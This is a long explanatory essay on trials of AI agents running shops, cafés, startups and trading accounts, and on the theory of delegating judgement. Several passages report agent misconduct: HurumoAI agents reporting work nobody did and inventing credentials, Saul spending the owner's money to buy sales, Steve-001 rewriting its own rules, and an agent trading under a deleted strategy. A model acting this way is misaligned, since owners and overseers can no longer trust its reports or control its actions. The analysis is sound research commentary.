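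In August Luna decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The agent had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, so it kept issuing warnings and arranging extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Humans at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Luna was too lenient, much as Claudius had been with its customers, although many people fear that an AI manager would be ruthless.

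The episode also complicates the claim that Andon's shops have no human decision-makers. Luna is on step four for stock and prices, but was on step two for its most serious staffing decision. In an IEEE Spectrum passage quoted by Slashdot, a clerk named Felix said it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back, because that would leave the sales floor unattended. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Luna has formal authority over the shop floor and Felix has much of the real authority. He still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

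### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in spring 2026, managed by an agent called Mona. Mona handles permits and supplies, and human baristas make the coffee. Lichtenberg reported that the café passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities, so Mona did at least some of the paperwork competently.

Mona was much worse at judging what the kitchen could use. In the first week of stocktaking, it ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, it suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The staff put its odder purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 gloves, on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes these examples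 from Andon's own account.

Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objects that the experiment wastes the time of people who never agreed to take part. Mona sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" whenever it wanted to undo an order. It also applied to the police for permission to put tables outside and enclosed a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the sketch back for revision. The café's accounts don't include this wasted time, so even a profitable agent could leave the people around it worse off. Willison thinks a human should approve any action that affects outsiders.

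The café isn't profitable. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days Mona's use of the model cost at least as much as the café took in. A cheaper model would not solve this, because the café's main problem is a lack of customers. If each sale brought in 100 kronor, an invented but fairly generous figure, ten sales would bring in 1,000 kronor, or roughly $100. That would hardly pay one barista for a day, even if Mona cost nothing.

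### Pion

Neither the shop nor the café had reported a profit when Andon Labs launched Pion in September 2026. Pion is the company's own platform for running businesses, now offered to other people. It gives agents email, telephone, banking and a web browser. Slashdot reported that Andon calls it an agent "designed to run any company fully autonomously". For now it is a research preview with a waiting list.

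Two shops that lose money are a poor advertisement for Pion, but Andon has presented it as a way to run far more real-world experiments than the company could run itself. Andon's main business is testing models for AI developers before release, according to Sources, and a shop that loses money in instructive ways is useful for that. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, is harsher and sees no clear purpose for Andon Market beyond marketing the startup. The shop could serve both purposes. In either case, Andon needs a profit less than an ordinary shopkeeper does, so it can tolerate problems such as a telephone that annoys customers.

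### A company with almost no people

The journalist Evan Ratliff staffed his startup, HurumoAI, with AI agents. He shared the role of chief executive with an agent called Kyle, and other agents ran technology, marketing and personnel. They worked through Lindy.AI, a service that gives each agent a persona, an email address and a phone number. Their main task was to create an app. Within three months they had a working prototype of Sloth Surf, which browses the web for procrastinators and emails them a summary. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the app had some users but the company had made no money.

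The agents' typical failure was reporting work that nobody had done. The technology chief described a 40% improvement in mobile performance when there had been no development. Kyle falsely claimed a Stanford degree and a seven-figure investment. Each false claim went into the agent's memory, and the agent treated it as fact from then on. Ratliff estimated that about 10% of what the agents told him was made up. An owner who cannot tell which reports are false has to check all of them, and Ratliff found that being the only human executive made more work for him.

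The agents also struggled to start and stop work. Without constant prompting, they generally let ongoing tasks lapse. But when Ratliff joked about a company offsite, they exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and dates and used up $30 of credit before he shut them down. Ratliff had also hired a human intern to see how people respond to an AI boss. An agent fired her by voicemail, then messaged her as though she still worked there.

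### One day with an app

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which came second among the agents running the simulated NovaMind, had a much harder time with a real business. Bottleneck Labs gave Saul, an agent running on the model, control of a simple iPhone app for 24 hours, along with a computer, an email account and instructions to grow the business as much as possible. The title of Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* puts the loss at $447. But Saul had only $350, with $250 in a bank account and $100 on a virtual card, and it ended the day with $250.50, so it lost $99.50 in cash. This was exactly the price of a campaign in which Saul hired 50 people to test the app.

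The other $347.50 cannot have come out of those balances. It may be the bill for the model. Saul used 320.7 million tokens (pieces of text) of input, which would make the price about $1.08 per million. That is plausible if the agent reread much of the same text at a discount. If the $347.50 was the model's bill, running the model cost more than three times as much as everything Saul bought for the business.

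The app gained five users, from 61 to 66, and no revenue. Saul edited the code competently, then spent most of the day looking for somewhere to advertise. Bot detection kept it off Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors blocked its advertising accounts. As the deadline approached, it emailed the app's existing testers repeatedly and changed the price six times in 12 hours, ending at zero. It set up its paid campaign to give testers an incentive to buy the app, which would have used the owner's money to generate sales. Bottleneck Labs presents this as cheating, and it was, though the instruction to grow as much as possible "now" encouraged it. One day is also a very short time to find customers, and Saul had to deal with a card service that didn't work and a crash that lost it three hours.

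### Three businesses bought for an agent

Skyfall AI has the best result so far. In July 2026 the startup planned to spend up to $1 million on a small business for its AI to run. By November its system of agents, Steve-001, was running three small digital businesses it had bought. One business's monthly revenue had risen by 127.7%. Another's was 3% below its level at purchase, and the third business was too new to judge, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*.

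Steve-001 also had a coordination problem similar to Ratliff's. During a website update, a growth agent assigned the work to an engineering agent, and the two kept passing it back and forth. One of them lacked the access to make the change. The system eventually rewrote its own rules and now has a coordinating agent to settle such disputes.

Buying existing businesses is a better test than opening a new shop, because their results can be compared with those from before the purchase. But Skyfall supplied the figures itself, and revenue is easy to raise. A business that takes $2,000 a month could increase that by 127.7%, to $4,554, by spending an extra $3,000 a month on advertising, which would leave its owner worse off. A new owner may also bring cash, a better website or higher prices, any of which could raise revenue under a human manager too. A human owner also sets Steve-001's direction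 and approves the most important decisions, so Skyfall's good result isn't evidence for full delegation.

### How much the trials can tell an owner

None of these trials had a control group. Many new shops run by people lose money in their first year, and a person with $100,000 and the same lease might have done no better than Luna. Someone with retail experience would probably have stocked more useful things, but that is a guess.

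Novelty distorts the results in both directions by attracting curious visitors, some of whom buy something, and people who want to see the agent fail. Publicity also affects which stories reach the public. Andon Labs has a stake in autonomous businesses, and its page on the website of its investor Y Combinator (*Andon Labs*) advertises organisations "without humans in the loop". That is a reason to discount its optimism, but not its accounts of exploding eggs and forgotten policies, which it had no need to publish. Those accounts may still over-represent funny mistakes, since dull ones, such as paying slightly too much for soap every week, don't make the news.

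Some of the failures happened largely because platforms blocked the agents, rather than because the agents showed poor judgement. LinkedIn banned Ratliff's agents under its rules against bots, and Saul could not get past a security check to post on a patients' forum, even though the forum's founder had given permission. Many suppliers and advertising channels on the real internet are built to keep software out, whereas in a simulator they all accept the agent. If platforms began to admit identified agents, the same models might do noticeably better without making better decisions.

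Other failures recur across models and operators. Agents give in to whoever is talking to them, forget rules they wrote themselves, and record things as done when they aren't. These patterns are better evidence of a real weakness than any single loss, though most of the examples come from models that were at least one generation old by December 2026.

### A fair trial

A fair trial would take many similar small businesses and assign each at random to an agent or a human manager, with the same cash, the same goal and the same legal powers. A third group, in which a human manager uses an AI assistant, would show whether full delegation adds anything. To detect a difference in average profit of *δ* between two groups, when profits vary between businesses with a standard deviation of *σ*, a researcher needs roughly

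*n* = 16*σ*²/*δ*²

businesses in each group. (This is the usual rule for an 80% chance of finding a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.) Suppose that annual profits typically vary by $20,000 and an owner cares about a difference of $10,000. The trial then needs 64 businesses per group, while Skyfall has three in total. Measuring each business against its own previous year could reduce that number considerably.

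The trial should last at least a year, to cover every season. Its organisers should announce in advance that they will measure profit after all costs, including the model's fees and the time people spend fixing the agent's problems. If an agent makes $2,000 a month but needs 30 hours of a founder's time, worth $50 an hour, the real gain is $500. Organisers should also log each intervention and count complaints from suppliers and officials. Staff should know that they work for an AI. One Andon Market employee learned this only towards the end of her job interview, and found it jarring. There should be no press coverage until the results are in, so that customers have no special reason to visit.

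Pion could eventually provide enough businesses for such a trial. But owners who join a waiting list for an AI manager are unusual, and those who do well will be more willing to publish their accounts. Andon Labs would have to assign some of the businesses to human managers and let someone else check the accounts.

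## Can agents invest well on someone's behalf?

An investor can judge an agent against a cheap fund that holds the whole market, which is a better benchmark than a shopkeeper has. An agent that earns less than the fund after costs, at the same risk, isn't worth having. But investing for someone else involves three jobs that need different skills: fitting a portfolio to the person's needs, beating the market, and choosing private companies to back. Researchers have mostly tested whether agents can beat the market, probably because that is the easiest to score, and agents have done badly at it. Results for the other two jobs are somewhat more encouraging, but there are fewer of them.

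### Fitting a portfolio to a person

Software was doing this job before language models could. A robo-adviser asks clients about their savings, plans and tolerance for losses, and a formula does the rest. In one textbook version, which the economist Robert Merton derived in 1969, a client should hold the share

*w* = *p* / (*γσ*²)

of her savings in stocks, where *p* is the return she can expect from stocks above that of cash, *σ* is the yearly volatility of stocks, and *γ* measures how much she dislikes risk. If stocks pay 5% more than cash and have a volatility of 20%, a client with a *γ* of 2 should hold about 63% in stocks, and one with a *γ* of 4 about 31%. The division is easy. The difficulty is *γ*, which hardly anyone knows about themselves and which people tend to revise in the middle of a crash.

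Even simple tools can help people whose investments are poorly diversified. In 2019 D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi studied an automated portfolio tool that an Indian brokerage offered its clients. Clients who had held fewer than five stocks became better diversified, and their portfolios became less volatile and performed better. Those who had already held more than ten stocks mostly traded more without earning more.

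Language models may instead push people away from diversification. *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan, 2026) collected stock recommendations from several models every day, so that no model could have seen later returns. The recommended portfolios were undiversified and leaned towards large companies whose shares had recently risen. The models chose stocks mainly by how much media attention the companies received. The portfolios earned no statistically significant abnormal return, so a household that followed them would have taken avoidable risks for no measurable reward. However, the models were asked only for stock recommendations, and the same models might well suggest an index fund to somebody who asked how to save for a pension.

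Agents are better at following a risk limit that someone else has chosen. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) added a rule telling an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% in cash when markets looked uncertain or nervous. The rule reduced the agent's share in stocks in all six comparisons, by about 30 percentage points, and cut its largest fall from a peak by 9.4 points.

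However, an agent can follow its owner's risk setting without managing risk well. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, describe two platforms on which their own company lets people run crypto-trading agents. On the newer one, where most accounts trade pretend money at live prices, users set a risk slider, and each step up raises an agent's leverage (the size of its position as a multiple of its stake) by about 0.4. But the typical leverage was five both in calm markets and in markets almost six times as volatile. Requiring agents to state how far the price could move before they lost their stake didn't change the positions they took. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later.

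A mechanical limit would have helped. Barton and colleagues calculated that an automatic order to sell each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39% of the position. An owner who delegates fully should therefore set her limits in the account itself, where they apply even if the agent loses or misinterprets its instructions. She still has to know what those limits should be, and working that out is much of a good human adviser's job.

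### Contests with live prices

The research lab Nof1 set up Alpha Arena, the best-known trading contest, to test whether a language model can trade systematically with minimal guidance (*Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*). In the first season, which ended on 3 November 2025, six models each traded cryptocurrencies with $10,000 of real money for just over two weeks. Four lost money. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished first with $12,231 and OpenAI's GPT-5 last with $4,126, a loss of 59%, although Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts that loss at 63%. An equal investment in all six would have lost about 30%, on ForkLog's figures. Nof1 then put $320,000 into a new season that included US shares, and ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks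 Off* named a leader after one day.

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) was a broader contest that tested 21 models with live prices and simulated trades. It ran for 50 trading days between August and October 2025 and covered 15 US stocks and Polymarket, a site where people bet on events such as a recession. All 21 models made money on the stocks, with returns between 1.8% and 6.3%, but 17 lost money on Polymarket. GPT-4.1 had the highest stock return and lost 34% on Polymarket. Models' risk-adjusted results in one market barely correlated with their results in the other, and their general ability barely correlated with their stock returns. The two markets may need different skills, as Yu and colleagues suggest, but luck would produce the same pattern.

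One piece of evidence against luck comes from delaying all the agents' trades by a few days, which should make no difference if they trade at random. On Polymarket, the delay cost the agents about 2%. In the stock market, a two-day delay improved returns by 0.03%, so there is little reason to think the agents' timing was good there.

*AI-Trader* (2025), a live test on US shares, Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies, also found poor returns and weak risk management in most agents. The older of the two platforms that Barton and colleagues describe tested far more agents, all with users' real money. For 21 days in February and March 2026, 3,505 accounts, each with its own agent running on the same Qwen model, traded 12 memecoins (cryptocurrencies based on jokes). Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit, and the typical account lost about half its money. The market was harsh, with a 2.3% fee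 on every swap and a rule that periodically eliminated the weakest coin, but an agent that served its owner well might have traded less or suggested not taking part.

### How long it takes to rule out luck

Suppose an agent really does beat the market by 2% a year, and the difference between its return and the market's has a yearly volatility of 20%. After *T* years, the average difference has a standard error of 20%/√*T*. The t-statistic, which compares the measured edge with its standard error, is therefore on average

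*t* = 2% × √*T* / 20% = √*T* / 10.

Researchers usually want a *t*-statistic of at least 2 before they accept that an investor has an edge, and this agent would need 400 years of returns to reach it. Even then, about half of all agents with this much skill would fall short through bad luck. Over fifty trading days, a fifth of a year, skill adds about 0.4% to this agent's return, while luck typically moves it by about 9% in either direction.

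Investors can shorten the wait by subtracting the part of the return that comes from the whole market or well-known investing styles, such as buying recent winners. The remainder, called alpha, is less noisy. In Wang's tests, a year's alpha had a standard error of about 7.2%.

| True edge per year | Years needed at 20% | Years needed at 7.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 207 |
| 2% | 400 | 52 |
| 5% | 64 | 8 |
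| 10% | 16 | 2 |

An edge of 10% a year would be extraordinary, and smaller edges are harder to distinguish from luck, so a two-year record is rarely enough to show that an agent invests well. Bad agents are easier to identify, because losing half the money is obvious without a long record.

A language model's returns also vary by chance from one run to the next. Wang ran the same model on the same days with different random seeds, and the final returns differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. In 2026, the average returns of the best and worst of the six models were only 8.7 points apart. Alpha Arena ran each model only once, so another run with the same models could easily have produced a different winner.

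One response is to collect results for longer. *When Agents Trade* (2025) describes an arena that trades every day and has no planned end, though it was only two months old at the time. Another is to measure how agents work as well as what they earn. *LiveMACE* (2026) did this for five models over about 30 days in April and May 2026. GPT-5.4 scored highest for tool use, Grok 4.20 for memory use, Gemini 3.1 Pro for following rules and DeepSeek V3.2 for working with other agents. An owner can learn such things in a month, but good scores on these measures don't guarantee a profit.

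### Look-ahead leakage

Backtests, which run a strategy on past prices, provide the years of data that contests lack. Their main weakness is look-ahead leakage, in which the model's decisions use information from after the simulated trading date.

For example, a share closes at $100 at 4 p.m. Five minutes later the company reports excellent profits, and the next day the share opens at $104 and closes at $103.50. A backtest that records the headline's date but not its time would wrongly let the agent buy at the $100 close and show a gain of 3.5%. A real investor could not have bought until the next morning, at $104, and would have lost about 0.5%.

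Wang measured this effect on real headlines from 2026, using a simple rule that buys a share after good company news and bets against it after bad news. When Wang matched headlines to prices by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When Wang matched them by the minute of publication and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.067% per trade. With $10,000 in each trade, the date-matched version makes about $14,200 over 444 trades, while the correctly timed version loses about $3,100 over 458.

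A language model tested on past markets may also be remembering what happened rather than predicting it. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without showing it any data. It named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction.

One remedy is to test a model only on the months after its training ended, as *StockBench* (2025) does, but such a test is short and goes out of date with each new model. Another is to hide what the model is trading. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) turns Apple's ticker into "STOCK_0026" and removes names such as iPhone and Tim Cook from the news. In *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), Zhu, Zhao and colleagues hid both names and dates in a test on Chinese shares, then asked ten models to identify the stocks. The best model named the right stock within five guesses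 about 10% of the time.

Hiding company names changed how the agents behaved. In a check by Zhu and colleagues, a model that could see a company's ticker recommended buying more of the stock as a "defensive blue-chip", although its only other data were figures derived from prices and trading volumes. Given the same figures without the ticker, it declined to trade in all 25 attempts.

Masking cannot fix a biased list of stocks. Wang's agents chose among 56 companies that are large today. An equal investment in all of them would have returned 40.1% in 2020, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index returned 17.2%. The list relies on hindsight, because nobody in January 2020 knew which companies would still be large in 2026.

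### What the longer tests found

Early studies of several trading agents reported returns far above the market's. Li, Kim and colleagues repeated some of those tests in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025). One agent, FinMem, was reported to have gained 62% on Tesla shares over six months. In the repeat, it gained 20% with one OpenAI model and 5% with another. Both results were still much better than holding Tesla, which lost 20%, but the agent did not reliably beat holding the other three stocks.

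Li and colleagues then extended the test to two decades and to randomly chosen companies, including some that had since left the stock market. They compared Sharpe ratios, which divide the return above cash by the volatility. Holding the shares scored 0.32, a second agent, FinAgent, scored 0.09, and FinMem scored −0.25. The agents did poorly even though their models had probably been trained on text about many of those years, which should have helped. They took too little risk when markets rose and too much when they fell. However, both agents ran on OpenAI models from 2024.

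The test by Zhu and colleagues used newer models and ran from January 2024 to April 2026. Five of the ten models beat the Chinese index, which rose 36.9%, and Qwen3.6-Plus made 85.3%. On a leaderboard that would look like skill. Zhu and colleagues split each day's return into three parts,

return = market + style + selection,

where selection is what remains after subtracting what any portfolio with the same general characteristics would have earned. Only Claude Opus 4.7 had a selection figure above zero, at 0.2%. Qwen's was −0.7%, so its profit came from the kind of stocks it held, and its choice among similar stocks added nothing. The worst, Kimi K2.6, lost 78 points through selection. A conventional statistical model, the best of 18 that the researchers tried, earned about as much as Qwen, and its largest fall from a peak was 7%, compared with Qwen's 24%.

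Wang found much the same in the United States, in 91 runs of six models covering the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. No run had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a margin of error from −4.7% to 0.1%, so a large average edge is very unlikely. Wang also compared every trade with the same trade in a random stock from the same industry on the same day, which gives thousands of data points instead of the single one from a yearly return. The agents scored 54 on this test, where 50 is chance. They preferred stocks with good news, but they earned about as much when Wang removed the headlines or replaced them with another company's.

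The agents timed the 2020 crash poorly. They held 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14% at the bottom in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. Many human investors make the same mistake, selling in a panic and buying back late, and people often hope a machine will be calmer.

Wang tested only small and mid-size models, which made one decision a week about some of the most closely studied companies in the world, where an advantage over other investors is hardest to find. A stronger model might do better. Barton and colleagues tested this in June 2026 by giving three models, including Claude Fable 5, the same 416 trading situations. They could not detect a difference in the quality of the decisions, although Fable 5 cost about 25 times as much to run as one of the others. The situations came from short-term crypto trading, where outcomes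 are close to random, so a test with a longer horizon might still show a difference.

### Professional money

The most favourable report about AI managing large sums comes from Bridgewater, the world's largest hedge fund. According to *Bridgewater* (2026), an article in the German outlet Finanzen.net, the firm's AI manages $4.5 billion and beats the market, but does not yet beat its own fund managers. Those managers are strong competition. Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater’s Pure Alpha up 18.4% YTD as macro strategy rebounds* (2026) reports that the firm's flagship fund gained 18.4% in the first nine months of the year.

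One successful fund is limited evidence. Firms tend to quietly close AI funds that lose money, so the funds that people still write about are better than average. Bridgewater's AI also presumably works with data, researchers and risk controls that a private investor's agent lacks. Mannix (2026), in *New LLMs are proving to be surprisingly good quants*, reports that progress in mathematics has made models plausible helpers in quantitative research. Helping with research is a more modest role, since a person still decides what to trade, but it may be where most of the value is for now.

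In a much-quoted 2025 Stanford study, deHaan and colleagues had a machine-learning system adjust the portfolios of real US mutual funds from 1990 to 2020, using public information. The adjusted portfolios beat 93% of the managers. The system was not a language model, so it could not have remembered news stories about the period. But the study was a backtest, and it gave one investor modern methods and computing power while everyone else in the market had those of the 1990s. An investor who uses the same method today competes with others who have it too.

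### Picking start-ups

Private companies ought to suit an agent better than public ones. They have no share price that already reflects what thousands of analysts know, and a venture capitalist can read only a limited number of applications. *VCBench* (2025) gave nine language models anonymised profiles of company founders and asked which would succeed. Several models did better than leading venture capital firms, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was already an old model, came first.

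The score combines precision *P*, the share of chosen founders who succeed, with recall *R*, the share of successful founders who are among those chosen:

*F*₀.₅ = 1.25*PR* / (0.25*P* + *R*).

The score gives more weight to precision than to recall, as an investor with money for only a few companies would. A picker who is right 30% of the time and finds 10% of the successes scores 0.21, while one who is right 10% of the time and finds 30% of the successes scores 0.12.

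A model's precision may be lower in practice than in a test, because it depends on how common success is. Suppose a model recommends half of the founders who will succeed and 5% of those who will fail. If one founder in ten succeeds, 53% of its recommendations are good. If one in fifty does, only 17% are. *VCBench* acknowledges this problem, which it calls prevalence shift. Removing identifying details from its data cut by more than 90% the risk that someone could recognise a founder, but a model that recognised even a few famous ones would gain an unfair advantage.

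Choosing founders is also only part of a venture capitalist's job. The *VCBench* score counts a modest success the same as a huge one, although a fund's profit often depends on one or two huge successes. Popular founders can choose among investors, so a fund may miss the deal it wants or pay too much for it. *VCBench* is therefore decent evidence that a model can help sort applications. To show that it can invest the money well, an agent would need a record of actual deals, which takes years to build because start-ups take years to grow.

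### When many investors use the same models

Suppose the models improve and one of them does find an edge. Its owner may not keep it for long. In 1980 the economists Grossman and Stiglitz showed that prices cannot reflect all available information if information costs money. If they did, nobody would pay for research, and there would be no research for prices to reflect. In their model, investors therefore buy information only until its benefit equals its cost:

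*ac* = ½ ln(*V*ₚ/*V*ᵢ).

Here *c* is the cost of the research and *a* measures how much investors dislike risk. *V*ₚ is the uncertainty about a share's value for an investor who sees only its price, and *V*ᵢ is the uncertainty for one who has also done the research. If *ac* is 0.1, the uninformed investor faces 22% more uncertainty than the informed one. If AI cuts the cost of research by 90% for everyone, the gap falls to 2%. In both cases, the informed investor is no better off than the uninformed one after paying for the research.

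Cheap AI research should therefore make prices more accurate without making the agents' owners rich. An owner can still profit from something others lack, such as her own data. Wang similarly concludes from the test results that people who build trading agents should supply the edge themselves and use the agent to trade on it.

Sharing a model also means sharing its mistakes. When many investors misjudge a share independently, their errors largely cancel out. If each of *n* investors makes an error of typical size *σ*, and any two errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the average error has a typical size of

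*σ*√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

If 1,000 investors each make errors of 10%, their average estimate is off by about 0.3% when the errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average is off by 5.5%, and adding more investors hardly reduces that.

On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents in the memecoin market that Barton and colleagues studied bought the same coin within an hour. All of them ran on one model and had only 12 coins to choose from, which made herding likely. The display also contributed, at least on the company's newer platform, where agents saw a list of the three coins that had risen most. They picked the third-ranked coin about 1.75 times as often as the fourth-ranked, which was not on the list. A platform could reduce this crowding by showing different lists to different agents.

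Using models from several companies may not do much to stop agents from making similar trades. In Wang's tests, all five models that traded actively, from three companies, tended to choose stocks with good news. Carlin and colleagues found that different models tended to choose companies in the media, and the Chinese test found that language models tended to buy volatile shares that had recently moved. Agents can also sell at the same time. When US shares fell sharply on 10 October 2025, most of the agents that Yu and colleagues were testing moved money into cash. Their simulated sales could not affect prices, but real sales on a large scale would push prices down further and give other agents a reason to sell.

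The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that wider use of AI in investment decisions could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike in a crisis, which would make the shock worse. Human investors herd too, and a market of agents would not necessarily be less stable than today's. But people react at different times, whereas in one sell-off on the memecoin platform the agents made 438 sales, typically less than ten seconds apart.

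## Which judgement calls are hard to hand over?

An AI agent will keep 30% of an investor's money in cash if she tells it to, but someone has to choose that figure. Choosing it takes judgement, which means deciding what to aim for and which risks to take when the odds or the goals are not given. Scholars have made four main arguments that such decisions are hard to delegate. Only one depends on how language models work, so better models alone will not resolve the other three. The evidence against these arguments comes from seventy years of research in which simple statistical rules often led to better decisions than experienced people made.

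### Choosing the decider

The economist Frank Knight made the oldest of these arguments in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for a danger whose odds people know, from calculation or from records of similar cases, and "uncertainty" for one whose odds nobody knows, usually because the situation is too unusual to group with others. An insurer can price a policy against a bakery fire because it has records of thousands of them. But nobody has records of bakeries that use only cricket flour, so nobody can calculate a fair price for insuring such a shop's profits. Its owner has to bear that uncertainty or find an investor who will. Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, point out that insurance is only part of the distinction. Knight's own best example of uncertainty was forming opinions about the future.

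An owner who hands over decisions is still left with uncertainty about whoever makes them. Knight illustrated this with a factory. A machine operator works with material that is never quite uniform, so nobody can predict his every movement, but the foreman can judge how well he copes with irregular material. The superintendent in turn judges whether the foreman picks good operators, and may do this well without being able to do the foreman's job. Even a hired manager at the top, with complete freedom to decide, has what Knight called a "routine" task, which is to use his best judgement and leave the consequences to others. The owners made the decision that matters when they appointed him.

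The same reasoning applies if an agent replaces the manager. The owner no longer sets prices or hires staff, but she chose the agent that does. If she asks a second agent to choose the first, the decision that matters becomes her choice of the second, and adding a third only moves that decision again. The chain ends with a person whose money is at risk, because the agents have no money of their own to lose.

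In *Internal organization*, Foss and Klein (2012) call the two levels original and derived judgement. Deciding to open a pharmacy in a particular town is original judgement, while the hired manager's decision to stock more flu tests is derived. According to *Original and Derived Judgment*, an earlier paper on the same theory, original judgement belongs only to owners, but they may delegate a wide range of other decisions to "proxy-entrepreneurs".

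This argument is sound, but it rules out very little. Knight's hired manager can already act freely, so the theory allows full delegation as long as the owner remains responsible for something. Original judgement also belongs to owners partly by definition. An owner who asks an agent which business to enter and follows its recommendation has still exercised original judgement, even though the agent did nearly all the thinking. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she has formal authority but little real authority.

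She may at least be able to choose her manager more carefully than Knight expected. He thought that people judge managers mostly by an intuitive reading of personality, and little by how they have handled similar problems. An owner can run an agent through the same simulated company on CEO-Bench a hundred times, which no human candidate would agree to. But the results may not carry over to her own business, and she has to judge the agent again whenever the vendor replaces the model.

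Knight also noticed that even true uncertainties become somewhat more regular in large groups, which weakens his argument. The owner of one unusual bakery cannot know her chance of failure, but an investor in 200 unusual small businesses may find that a similar share fails each year, and can plan for it. If agents make small businesses cheap to run, more owners could spread their uncertainty this way. It would work less well if one model ran all 200 businesses, because they would share its mistakes.

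### Goals that nobody wrote down

Even when an owner only wants money, her agent's goal is hard to state in one line. She usually wants money for many years, and this month's accounts are a poor guide to how much she will make over that time. Knight, by contrast, thought that managers never have to judge goals, because the only end of a business is to make money and its founders settled that before it opened.

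*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward that a designer specifies for an AI system to a contract between people. Such contracts are usually incomplete, because nobody can foresee and describe every situation they would need to cover. The instructions an owner gives an agent are incomplete in the same way.

Suppose an agent must choose between two plans. Plan A shows a profit of 100 but causes 40 of harm that the accounts don't record, such as exhausted staff and customers who won't come back. Plan B shows a profit of 80 and causes no harm. Plan A is worth 60 to the owner and plan B is worth 80. An agent told to maximise recorded profit picks A, which leaves the owner 20 worse off than B would.

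She could try to record the harm. If the accounts capture a share *r* of it, the agent compares

100 − 40*r* with 80,

and it switches to plan B once *r* is above one half. So the accounts don't have to be perfect, but she has to know that this kind of harm exists and capture more than half of it.

A more capable agent can make the problem worse. An agent that finds only plan B leaves the owner with 80. A more capable one also finds plan A, chooses it, and leaves her with 60. An even more capable one might find a plan C, with a recorded profit of 130 and unrecorded harm of 100, which leaves her with 30. The harder an agent searches for recorded profit, the more likely it is to find plans that look good because somebody left out a cost.

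In 1991 Holmström and Milgrom analysed this problem in human employees who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the employer pays for the measured tasks, employees shift effort to them from the others. A teacher paid by test scores, for instance, spends more time on the test and less on encouraging curiosity. When the tasks compete for the same effort and the unmeasured one is essential, the best contract can be a flat wage, even if the employer can measure the other task perfectly. Holmström and Milgrom also suggested giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

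An agent has no wage, but its instructions have a similar effect. Telling it to run the shop well, without naming a number to maximise, is like paying a person a flat wage. A flat wage works with people who take some pride in the job. With an agent, the owner has to rely on the habits its training produced, and Claudius, the agent in Anthropic's office shop, habitually gave discounts to anyone who asked. Separating the tasks seems more promising. An owner could leave stock orders to the agent and manage the staff herself.

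Human contracts have gaps too, but courts, customs and common sense fill most of them. In 2018, before language models had become good at this, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed building AI that can draw on the same sources, as people do when they read a contract. A current model has read a great deal about law, manners and business, so an owner doesn't have to list obvious prohibitions, such as setting fire to a competitor's premises. This fills gaps well when an owner wants what most owners want, but it doesn't help much if she would rather earn less than dismiss her brother-in-law and has never said so.

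People who delegate decisions may not know their own goals until a question comes up. Hullman, a computer scientist, makes this point in *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a published debate among eight scholars. She argues that if a firm works out its goals while making strategy, people have to stay involved to check that the strategy still reflects those goals. A good agent should stop and ask whenever it is unsure, but then a person is making the decision again.

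### Strategies without precedent

The argument that does depend on how language models work comes from *Theory Is All You Need* (Felin and Holweg, 2024). Language models learn from past text, while a new strategy starts from a belief that past evidence does not support. Felin and Holweg call this mismatch a "data-belief asymmetry", and their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no bird heavier than 50 pounds can fly, and concluded that human flight was impossible. Centuries of failed attempts supported his conclusion, and Lord Kelvin agreed with it. Anybody who matched their beliefs to the evidence would have given up. The Wright brothers had a theory of how a wing produces lift, and used it to design experiments that produced data nobody had collected before.

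Felin and Holweg also imagine a language model trained in 1633 on everything written up to then. Nearly all of those books put the earth at the centre of the universe, so the model's output would have described Galileo as deluded.

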